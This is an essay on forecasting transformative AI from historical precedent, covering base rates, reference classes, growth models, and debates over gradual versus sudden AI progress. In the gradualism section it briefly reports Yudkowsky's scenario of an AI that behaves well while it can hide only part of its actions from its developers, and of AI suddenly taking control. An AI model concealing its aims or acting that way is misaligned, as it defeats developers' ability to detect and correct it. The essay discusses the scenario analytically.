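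### One project in four classes

A forecaster who wants a number may use a base rate instead of a single precedent. This raises a different difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ greatly.

Suppose a company promises that its new AI system will raise the output of most office workers by half within ten years. The company will sell the system as software, and an army is paying for part of the work. Most industries could use it, which would make it a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Nobody yet knows how to make it reliable, so it also depends on an unsolved scientific problem. A forecaster looks up how often past projects of each kind did what their founders promised within ten years, and finds these (invented) figures:

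| The project as a | Past cases | Promises kept | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software product | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Weapon | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Unsolved scientific problem | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| General-purpose technology | 20 | 1 | 5% |

All four descriptions are true, so the forecaster can't reject any of them as a mistake. More data would not help much, because with 200 software products the typical sampling error is only about 3.5 percentage points, while the gap between the highest and lowest rates is 55 points.

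The forecaster could use only cases that fit all four descriptions, but there may be none. A narrower class contains cases more like the new one, but fewer of them. The average of the four rates is 26 per cent, but using it makes sense only if each rate deserves equal weight. Giving software 70 per cent of the weight and the others 10 per cent each produces about 47 per cent, while giving the 70 per cent to general-purpose technologies produces about 14 per cent. The choice of weights therefore still depends on the forecaster's opinion of what the project most resembles.

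Some of the gap between the rates comes from comparing different promises. A software company may promise only to release a product, which is much easier than changing how most offices work. Stating the outcome exactly and dropping cases that involved an easier one would probably bring the rates closer together. The remaining gap reflects real uncertainty, which a range represents more honestly than a single figure.

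Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises not only for those who define probability as frequency, as people often assume, but also for the other main accounts of probability. On Hájek's view, conditional probabilities are the basic ones. The chance of success given that something is a software product can be clear, and the problem arises when someone wants the chance of success with no condition attached.

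*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for people who make many predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with thousands of customers can compare its predictions with what happened and adjust its reference classes. A forecaster of transformative AI cannot do this yet, because they have only one case and no results.

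### The "outside view"

People who use base rates often say they are taking the outside view, as opposed to an inside view based on the details of the case. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that the term now covers many other methods. He has heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias by feel, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He lists one model of AI timelines as both an outside view and an inside view, and he guesses that only about 20 per cent of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

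Kokotajlo objects that the term "outside view" can give a claim credibility it lacks. Someone who says that sudden AI is unlikely "on the outside view" may have counted how many technologies in a set of past cases advanced abruptly, or may only find the idea strange. The research that supports using reference classes does not support the second kind of judgment. Kokotajlo also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which he says have lower standards because the cases can be fewer and less similar. He remains enthusiastic about reference classes, but recommends that people name the method they use.

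There is good reason for enthusiasm about reference class forecasting. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story of how he came across the method some fifty years earlier. Kahneman and several colleagues were writing a school textbook and expected to finish in about two years. One of them, an expert on curricula, had made the same estimate as everyone else, but then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had given up and the others had taken at least seven years. The book took about eight years.

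Forecasting tournaments provide broader evidence. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews one run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Participants who took a short course made more accurate predictions than those who did not. The course taught them to begin with comparison classes, but it also taught other skills, and most of the questions concerned events within about a year, so this is weaker support for using base rates over decades.

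A base rate also limits how much a persuasive story should change a forecast. AI Impacts' rate implies a 5 per cent chance of a large jump in a single trend over 50 years. Suppose a forecaster starts from that figure, then finds evidence that is four times as likely if AI will make such a jump as if it will not. The forecaster's probability should rise to about 17 per cent. Someone who forgot the base rate and started from even odds would reach 80 per cent on the same evidence.

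### How precedents distort an estimate

AI Impacts' sample and the collections of failed forecasts show that searching for striking cases can produce misleading precedents. Even a fairly chosen precedent can mislead, because everyone now knows how it ended.

Knowing that a project succeeded can make its success look inevitable. Suppose five past projects each began with about a 40 per cent chance of success, and all of them worked. A writer who traces the steps that led to each success may conclude that the projects were bound to work, and so give a similar new project a 95 per cent chance instead of 40.

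Hindsight can also make a success look much luckier than it was. Suppose an invention depended on six steps, each with an even chance of working. The chance that all six would work was one in 64. But if 40 independent routes of the same difficulty could have led to the invention, the chance that at least one would work was 47 per cent. The Manhattan Project, for example, pursued several routes in parallel, so the failure of one need not have prevented the bomb.

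The best protection against hindsight is evidence written before the outcome, such as LIGO's predicted detection rates, because it records possibilities that people later forgot. Listing other routes to the same result also helps, since a result can look miraculous if we consider only the route that produced it.

Precedents can also share a cause, and several that do may provide little more evidence than one. For example, Soviet engineers built the R-7 intercontinental missile to carry a nuclear warhead, then used the same rocket to launch the first satellite. Counting the atomic bomb, the missile and the satellite as three separate sudden advances may therefore overstate the evidence.

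Suppose a forecaster has five sudden precedents, each twice as likely to have happened if important technologies usually arrive suddenly as if they usually do not. If the cases are independent, together they favour the first hypothesis by 2⁵, or 32 to one. Starting from even odds, the forecaster should be 97 per cent confident. If all five resulted from a single arms race, they favour it by only two to one, and the right figure is 67 per cent. Statisticians use a simple formula for averages when every pair of cases has the same correlation, r:

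effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between cases (r) is 0.5, five cases provide as much evidence as about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more cases never raises that figure above two. A forecaster can reduce the error by grouping precedents by cause and looking for others from different centuries, countries and funding sources.

A third distortion comes from choosing the precedent after the conclusion. Fisher and Severini cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's view that optimists and pessimists about AI differ more in mood than on technical questions. Someone who starts from a mood can usually find a technology that fits it, since some technologies arrived quickly and others slowly.

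A forecaster can guard against this by stating the rule that makes a precedent relevant, then applying it to every case it covers. Suppose someone cites the atomic bomb because a government spent enormous sums on a defined technical goal. The same rule also covers fusion power, on which governments spent heavily for decades without getting a power station. Adding fusion lowers the success rate from 100 per cent to 50 per cent. Two cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but the forecaster can no longer treat the bomb as typical without explaining why fusion turned out differently.

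### Whether analogies improve forecasts

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a procedure that makes some of these errors harder to commit. They asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight difficult conflicts. Some experts relied on unaided judgement. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the conflict they were predicting. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, so the experts did not choose it themselves.

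Unaided experts predicted conflicts correctly 32 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance, while experts using structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. Those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time. They may have known more to begin with or had easier conflicts to predict, so this does not prove that a second analogy improves a forecast. Whether experts worked alone or together made no difference to their accuracy.

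In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, role-playing predicted decisions more accurately than structured analogies did. Students acted out the conflicts as the people involved, and their decisions matched the real ones 62 per cent of the time. Game theorists did no better than chance. The most accurate method therefore recreated the conflict instead of comparing it with others, which fits Norton's advice to study the target.

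These experiments are encouraging for people who want to use precedents, but forecasting technology is harder. The experts in the study could choose from a short list of outcomes and draw on many past conflicts. Someone forecasting AI usually has to estimate a date, and few technologies have changed society as much as the industrial revolution did.

Outside experiments, people rarely use analogies so carefully. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews with officials and declassified documents to study American decisions about Vietnam in 1965. The dominant precedents were the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and the 1954 French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Khong argues that these analogies helped shape the decisions, not just justify them. According to a reader's summary of the book, officials relied most on Korea when they decided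 to bomb North Vietnam in February and send ground troops in July, and kept to their analogies as contrary evidence mounted.

Part of the trouble was how leaders chose their precedents. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) quotes Khong's observation that they select analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities". Khong studied one set of decisions, so his work cannot show how often analogies mislead governments, or what officials would have done without them. But it does warn against relying on the first precedent that comes to mind. Dien Bien Phu was a reason to expect failure, and a procedure like Green and Armstrong's would at least have listed it alongside Korea, with a rating for each.

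### The inference from gravitational waves to AI

Someone who cites the detection of gravitational waves as evidence that AI will arrive suddenly is making roughly this argument:

1. Detectors found nothing for years, then found signals regularly after a moderate gain in sensitivity.
2. This happened because the number of detectable events grows with the cube of sensitivity.
3. The amount of valuable work AI can do depends just as steeply on something that is improving steadily.
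4. That input is close to the level at which AI would become transformative.
5. So transformative AI may arrive suddenly, and soon.

The first step is true of the number of detections, and it does not depend on hindsight because forecasts were published before 2015. The second step meets Hesse's causal condition and Bartha's requirement of a prior association unusually well, because an equation explains why the change was sudden, and few historical precedents have one.

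The third step requires a fact about AI. One candidate is that many jobs are long chains of tasks in which a single mistake ruins the result. If a job has 100 tasks and an AI system gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the job with probability p¹⁰⁰. That is 0.6 per cent when p is 0.95, 37 per cent when p is 0.99 and 90 per cent when p is 0.999. A system could therefore improve gradually at each task, fail at almost every such job for years, and then begin to succeed at most of them.

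Whether real work is like this is an empirical question, as it was for the Reynolds analogy. If people or the AI system itself can catch mistakes along the way, the chance of success rises more gradually. Jobs also differ in length, so AI would master short ones first, and the effect on the whole economy would be smoother than the effect on any one job. These differences could make the analogy fail. Gravitational waves already existed, whereas AI has to be built, but this difference does not affect how steeply results depend on the input, so it is not an objection to this step.

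LIGO's builders could calculate roughly how sensitive their instrument had to be to detect gravitational waves, which already existed. Nobody has a similar calculation for AI, so LIGO's success can't be used to predict when an AI breakthrough will arrive. A base rate for such searches would also have to include the unsuccessful search for dark matter, so anyone who picks LIGO because it succeeded will overestimate how close the next success is.

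So the conclusion can't include "soon", and "may" can mean only that a sudden arrival is worth investigating, since one case gives no probability. To get a probability, a forecaster would have to measure how often successive AI systems make uncorrected mistakes in long jobs, and how quickly that rate is falling. LIGO might be a reason to make those measurements, but it would add nothing to the forecast once they were made.

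## How historical precedent is used to forecast transformative AI

One case such as LIGO cannot give a probability for AI, so some forecasters have looked for one in larger sets of past cases. Tom Davidson, then at the American funder Open Philanthropy, made an unusually explicit attempt. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet built AGI. How likely should this person think AGI is in the coming years? (Davidson's AGI can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.)

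### Years of failure as evidence

A forecaster using Davidson's method first chooses p, the chance that the first year of research would succeed. The forecaster assumes that the true chance is the same every year but unknown, so each failure is a sign that it is low. After n years of failure, the estimate for the next year is

1 ÷ (1/p + n)

To find the chance of success within m years, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of failure together and subtracts the result from one. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

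chance of success within m years = m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's central value for p is 1/300. By 2026 researchers had been trying for 70 years, so the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is 10 ÷ (299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6 per cent. Other values of p give very different results:

| First-year chance, p | Chance of success in the first 100 years | Chance in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
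| 1/2 | 99% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.3% |

The top row follows a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for someone who knows nothing about how likely an event is. Davidson rejects it because it would have given AGI a 91 per cent chance of arriving within ten years of 1956, and people already knew then that ambitious projects rarely succeed so fast.

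If p, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/300, then 70 years of failure reduce the chance for the next year only to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from seven decades without success. These failures alone therefore cannot justify a ten-year chance far below 2.6 per cent. A forecaster who gives such a low figure must have thought AGI extraordinarily hard from the start.

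Davidson uses historical precedent to choose p, drawing on four reference classes. The one he trusts most contains ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and makes his estimate more cautious because he picked successes. The second class is inventions that transformed work and society. These are much rarer, with perhaps two in all of history, which suggests a p below 1/130. The third is notable open conjectures in mathematics. Each has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, according to data from AI Impacts, but Davidson doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. The last class, transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build, is a check on the others. There were perhaps ten in 2020, and if each had a p much above 1/100, the method would predict implausibly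 many of them in a short time.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figure by a factor of three or more. A factor of three in either direction gives a ten-year chance of between 1 and 5.6 per cent. The reference class problem remains, but readers can see which judgement produced the answer and substitute their own.

### What the calendar leaves out

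In 2020 the same formula gave a 2.7 per cent chance of AGI in the following ten years. Six years later the estimate was very slightly lower, despite rapid progress in AI, because the only evidence the formula uses is that AGI has not arrived. It would give the same answer if AI systems had not improved at all since 1956.

Davidson lists this omission among the method's weaknesses. In 2021 he thought it made near-term estimates too high, since the best AI systems were far from AGI. By late 2026 AI could do far more, so the omission now probably makes the estimates too low.

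The formula also gives AGI its highest chance of arriving in the first year of research, which makes little sense if AGI requires several separate achievements. Davidson tried versions that require more than one achievement, while keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25 per cent. These versions move probability from the early decades to later ones. As of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent.

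Counting effort instead of years makes a larger difference. Davidson prefers to count an attempt as each 1 per cent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research in general, so a year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. This increases both past failures and future attempts, but the future attempts matter more when p is small. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 per cent. If AI research has kept growing at that pace, the chance for the ten years after 2026 rises from 2.6 to about 5 per cent.

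Davidson's estimate rises further when the unit counted is a 1 per cent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Computing became about 100 billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, and developers were also spending more on it, so he expected a great many of these increases by 2036. His central estimate is then 15 per cent. Part of the rise comes from giving half the weight to versions that leave out most of the earlier failures, because they start counting only recently, when computers became powerful enough to compare with a brain.

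Davidson combined these approaches into an overall probability of 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent. The versions that count effort are better than those that count calendar years, because their forecasts change with the amount of effort. But they still don't take into account what AI systems can do.

### Growth as a series of stages

Other forecasters treat transformative AI as the next in a short series of large accelerations in economic growth. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the current rate. At that pace, output would double roughly every three or four years.

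The economist Robin Hanson estimated how large the next acceleration might be. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes history as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson uses the size of the largest animal brains for the earliest period because world output before the first humans was zero.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
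|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If the next acceleration is the same size as one of these three, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Such accelerations may happen because a faster way of growing becomes feasible only when the economy is large enough. Hanson calls the forecast "fantastic" but points out that a forecast of the earlier accelerations would have sounded just as fantastic to people living before them. In a later version of the paper, Hanson writes only that history "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

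The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks looks very narrow for a forecast based on so few cases. Only two of the accelerations, to farming and to industry, happened within an economy. The doubling time halved 7.9 times in the acceleration to farming and 7.2 times in the acceleration to industry. If such numbers follow a bell curve, these two cases give a 95 per cent range for the next doubling time of an hour and a half to seven years. Adding the comparison with animal brains narrows the range to between three and a half days and seven weeks, so almost all the precision comes from a case that has nothing to do with economic output.

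The forecast also depends on the choice of equation. Hanson fitted the same history almost as accurately with an equation that has four economic modes instead of three, which allows the next doubling time to be anywhere from 18 days to four years. His preferred equation has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. It implied that the economy was still speeding up towards a doubling time of six years, but output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

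### Growth that speeds itself up

David Roodman, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate modes with a single process. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × (world output)ᴮ

Here s is a constant. If B is zero, output grows by the same percentage every year, and if B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In a technical companion, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from figures going back to 10,000 BC.

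With that value, each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7 and the one after that 9.3. At that rate, an infinite number of further doublings would fit into 43 years, so the equation predicts infinite output at a definite date. Once Roodman allows for random shocks, such as plagues and wars, the median date is 2047.

The acceleration occurs because any number of people can use an idea at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, machines and skills doubles output, in effect creating a second copy of the economy. Doubling the technology as well makes both copies twice as productive, so output rises to four. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can add four units of each input instead of one, bringing each to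 six and output to 36.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a forecast of infinite output. He thinks the economy may grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

Similar extrapolations have already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this kind of curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the exact day as a joke. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved, and the date has now passed. Fisher and Severini describe an earlier case, in which the American historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal production and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

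These failures show that a curve can fit the past well and still miss a change in what drives growth, but they do not prove that growth will never speed up again. For most of history, extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Now richer societies tend to have fewer children. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, argues that this explains why growth has not sped up since about 1880, and that it could speed up again if extra output led to more people, as it once did. AI might restore the link, since a company can spend extra income on computers that do the work of additional researchers. Whether it will depends on AI itself and cannot be predicted from ancient population figures.

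### How much two revolutions can prove

The figures are also open to doubt. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traced a widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that the speedup continued a much older trend, and a single transition fits the data at least as well.

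In reply, Christiano agreed that the early figures are very noisy. A 50 per cent error in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to remove the apparent speed-up between ancient and medieval times. But he thought this noise should mostly return people to their starting assumptions, and that steady acceleration is the simpler assumption. A model with several separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He added that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better.

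Roodman's own tests partly support Garfinkel. When he fitted his equation only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of his simulations. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, and has been surprisingly low since 1990. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in separate episodes, and that these may all be over. But he noted that separate episodes, such as those Hanson describes, do not rule out something like a singularity. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data.

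Economists do not agree on which transitions to count. Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, tends to rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If productivity is 100 and rises by 2 a year, for example, its growth rate is 2 per cent at first but only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. On this view, the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again find that this pattern fits better than percentage growth. Productivity is not the same as total output, so these results do not directly contradict Hanson or Roodman. But Philippon has three transitions in the past four centuries, while Hanson has one.

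The history of growth is therefore good evidence that the growth rate can change greatly, and a reason to doubt that 3 per cent a year is permanent, but it is very poor evidence about when the next change will come or how large it will be.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

A forecaster could know that growth would speed up without knowing whether the change would come through many improvements or one decisive system. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to develop as farming and industry had, with each invention providing a starting point for others. Christiano defended a similar view against Yudkowsky in written exchanges in 2021. A summary of part of these exchanges, *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, calls the two positions gradualism and catastrophism.

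Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one. That system would already change the world almost as much, so the better one would arrive in an economy that AI had already transformed. He expects this because developers will be trying to make AI useful, and progress tends to be smooth on whatever people work hard to improve.

AI Impacts gives an economic reason to expect such smoothness. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who could make only slower guns would be willing to spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first fast gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so bullet speed would jump but value for money might not. The group admits that this argument is theoretical and has little evidence behind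 it, although the cost of the first atomic bombs fits it. The argument also requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is, and AI developers may not.

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first but denies that it usually has nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining, but that made no practical difference. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Yudkowsky thinks such steps look gradual only on measures that people choose afterwards, such as the share of the design that was new.

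Yudkowsky's two examples, the Wright Flyer and the first nuclear reactor, support him only on certain measures. The Wright Flyer was a decisive step if the goal was to fly at all, but it was almost useless as transport, and no aircraft crossed the Atlantic non-stop for another 16 years. The reactor proved that a chain reaction could sustain itself but produced almost no power. Christiano's claim is about economic and military effects, which were small at first for both inventions. The atomic bomb is a better example for Yudkowsky because it had an enormous military effect at once and no slightly weaker nuclear bomb came before it.

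Yudkowsky also describes a threshold that has no close parallel in older technologies. An AI that wanted to act against its developers, but could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing, would have good reason to behave well until it could hide everything. A small improvement in ability could then cause a very large change in behaviour, with little warning. This argument depends on AI systems having such goals, which the history of technology cannot show either way.

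Ordinary economic growth cannot settle the dispute for some time. Yudkowsky expects the economy to stay close to its usual path until AI suddenly takes control, so several more years of normal growth would not count against his view. Christiano would expect to see a sector automated by AI, which he suggested might double every year or two and add five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy.

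A calculation shows how this could happen without any jump in the technology. Suppose the automated sector starts at 1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. Total growth is 4 per cent in the first year, 15 per cent in the fifth and 37 per cent in the seventh. People who watched only total output would see little change for several years and then a dramatic one, which they could have predicted from the start by tracking the automated sector. The two men did find one nearer-term test, a bet on AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

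### Reasons to think AI is different

AI Impacts' low base rate for jumps would matter less if some feature of AI made jumps likely. Arguments that AI has such a feature most often draw on the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees diverged recently in evolutionary terms and have similar brains, yet only humans build power stations. A small improvement in AI might therefore produce a similar leap in its abilities.

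AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the things humans are now so good at, and it is not clear that early humans survived and reproduced much better than their relatives. Developers aiming for human abilities could probably have made something the size of a chimpanzee's brain that did human work, though rather badly. Human success may also owe more to language, which lets people build on one another's ideas, than to a large difference between individual brains.

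Christiano gives much the same answer. Yudkowsky objects that this answer explains why AI might develop differently but not why it should develop smoothly. Natural selection made fairly small changes to an ape's brain, and the resulting humans could eventually do nuclear physics, although nothing had selected for it. So at least one small change in design can produce very general abilities. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such a change is impossible, but it does not show that AI developers will come across one, or that they will do so before less general systems have transformed the economy.

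A related argument is that if larger brains explain much of human success, giving AI more computing power might bring unexpectedly large gains. AI Impacts answers that developers would notice this and would already be using enormous amounts of computing power by the time AI approached human ability. Developers have since done roughly what AI Impacts predicted. The gains from larger systems have also been regular enough for researchers to describe them with "scaling laws", equations that relate a system's measured performance to the resources used to train it. This regularity is evidence against a sudden gain from size alone, at least on the measures that the laws predict.

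Some people think intelligence depends on a single key algorithm, whose discovery could cause a sudden jump in AI. AI Impacts replies that simple inventions have rarely caused jumps, and that researchers may already have the key idea in deep learning, the method behind current AI. If so, the sudden step has already happened, and the remaining work of adding computing power and making adjustments would normally bring gradual progress.

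The owner of the first AGI could immediately run millions of copies of it, which is another possible source of a jump. Copying can make a jump larger, but it cannot create one if the previous system was nearly as good and equally widespread. Companies can already copy any software cheaply, and AI Impacts notes that a new audio player does not transform the world, because it replaces millions of copies of a slightly worse one.

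### AI that improves AI

The argument from feedback is harder to answer with historical examples. People have always done the research that improves AI. If AI systems take over that work, each improvement could make the next one come sooner. AI Impacts notes that this could look like a discontinuity to people living through it, though it would not strictly be one, since each step would be only a little faster than the last.

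The group was not persuaded, because feedback loops are common and very few become fast enough to dominate the world. It said that a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its mind. Davidson's report contains an equation, taken from the economist Charles Jones, that can serve as a starting point:

yearly progress = δ × L × Aᵠ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if they use up the easy ideas.

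Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research it can do rises in proportion to the level of technology, A. Yearly progress is then proportional to A × Aᵠ, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to Aᵠ. If φ is 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time the technology becomes four times as good, and progress accelerates. If φ is −0.5, the growth rate halves instead, and the feedback gradually fades. Whether the feedback loop raises the growth rate therefore depends on φ, which people would have to measure.

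The equation also leaves out other things research needs, such as computing power for experiments or suitable data. Tom Davidson now works at the research group Forethought, whose page on him lists a 2026 article titled *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat AI's contribution to AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in ability. They suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They recommend that the leading companies measure this automation in a standard way, but warn that competition may make companies unwilling to share the results. Outsiders would then have to guess how much of AI research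 is automated.

AI Impacts was right to ask for more than the existence of a feedback loop. But its observation that most loops stay small is weak evidence about AI's loop, because no earlier technology could do the research needed to improve itself. Measuring directly how much AI speeds up research would be far more useful than listing more feedback loops.

### Rival views of history

Fisher and Severini would not expect such measurements to end the argument. They divide participants into "transformationalists", who think AGI is coming and will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. They say the two camps differ on three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and how technology progresses over the long term.

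The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts transformative AI by extending a historical pattern of accelerating progress. He accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but argues that a new technology always takes over and improves even faster, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He traces this pattern back to the beginning of the universe and expects it to lead to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. His forecast depends heavily on the pattern being a law, which a sceptic can deny while accepting every one of his examples.

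Fisher and Severini distinguish such "strong" transformationalists, who think the outcome is inevitable, from "weak" ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who think it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. They argue that the strong view carries a heavy burden of proof. It can also help bring about what it predicts, because people who are sure that AGI is coming have a reason to race to build it first.

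This account fits the arguments about growth well, because Hanson, Roodman and Garfinkel had similar data and disagreed mainly about what pattern it showed. It fits the feedback argument less well. AI Impacts and Yudkowsky have different expectations about history, but researchers could measure the speed of AI-driven research, and a clear result ought to shift both their views.

### What current forecasts rely on

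Historical base rates now play a small part in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues list expert surveys, prediction markets and other crowd forecasts, models based on computing power, extrapolation from measured trends, and signals from financial markets, but have no separate category for historical base rates. They think that trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws have predictive value, but they call forecasting methods in general immature. Nobody can yet check how well calibrated AGI forecasters are, because few of their forecasts have come due, and the standard tests of AI ability often stop being useful within two years. They recommend bringing in historians of technology and other specialists to challenge assumptions that forecasters share.

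Forecasts based on different methods have all moved earlier. In early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers, taken in 2023, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That was 13 years earlier than in the survey of the year before. A change that large in one year could not come from history, which had hardly changed. It probably came from what AI systems had started to do. (Roodman's median of 2047 is a coincidence, since he was forecasting economic output.)

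Precedent seems to matter more for what happens after that. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Part of that gap comes from how the survey worded its questions, which can move answers by ten years or more. But full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, and researchers have no measured trend for how AI transforms a whole economy. They have to make assumptions about how quickly people adopt new technologies, and past cases such as electric motors are the obvious source.

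Forecasters can still use a base rate to check forecasts based on measured trends. Davidson's central figure of 2.6 per cent for the ten years after 2026 corresponds to odds of about 37 to one against. Someone who starts there and concludes that AGI has an even chance of arriving within the decade must believe that AI's recent progress is about 37 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it is not. Someone who starts from the 5 per cent estimate, which comes from counting research effort, need only believe that the progress is 19 times as likely. A forecaster who starts from the estimate based on computing power should not count the growth of computing power as new evidence, because the estimate already includes it.

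## Whether AI itself has advanced by jumps

AI has its own records and forecasts, so people can look for abrupt progress there as well as in the history of ships and bombs. They can look for abruptness in three senses, which are jumps above a trend, changes in growth rate and surprises. The fourth sense is a short lag before wide effects, and that lag depends more on how quickly organisations adopt AI than on how AI improves.

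### Chess, images and Go

In 1967 Mac Hack became the first computer program to win a tournament game against a person. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The ratings of chess programs had been climbing fairly smoothly long before that match and kept climbing afterwards, though many people remember it as a turning point. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the ratings equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, only a much smaller one in the late 2000s. Deep Blue's victory was a threshold effect, in which a steadily rising rating passed that of the best human player.

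AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, looks more like a jump. Contestants' programs had to name the object in a photograph and could make five guesses. The best program was wrong 28.2 per cent of the time in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet was wrong only 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. By AI Impacts' formula, AlexNet was 3.4 years ahead of a straight-line trend, or 4.9 years ahead of an exponential one. Both trends rest on only two earlier points, so the finding of a jump is not robust. Errors then fell faster than before, to 3.6 per cent by 2015, which suggests that the rate of progress changed as well.

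In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier Go programs, had guessed that a machine might need another ten years to do this. Other specialists had expected it within five. AlphaGo ran on far more computing power than earlier programs, so it is hard to say how far its method alone put it above the trend. The win clearly surprised some experts, but it is weaker evidence that Go programs improved abruptly.

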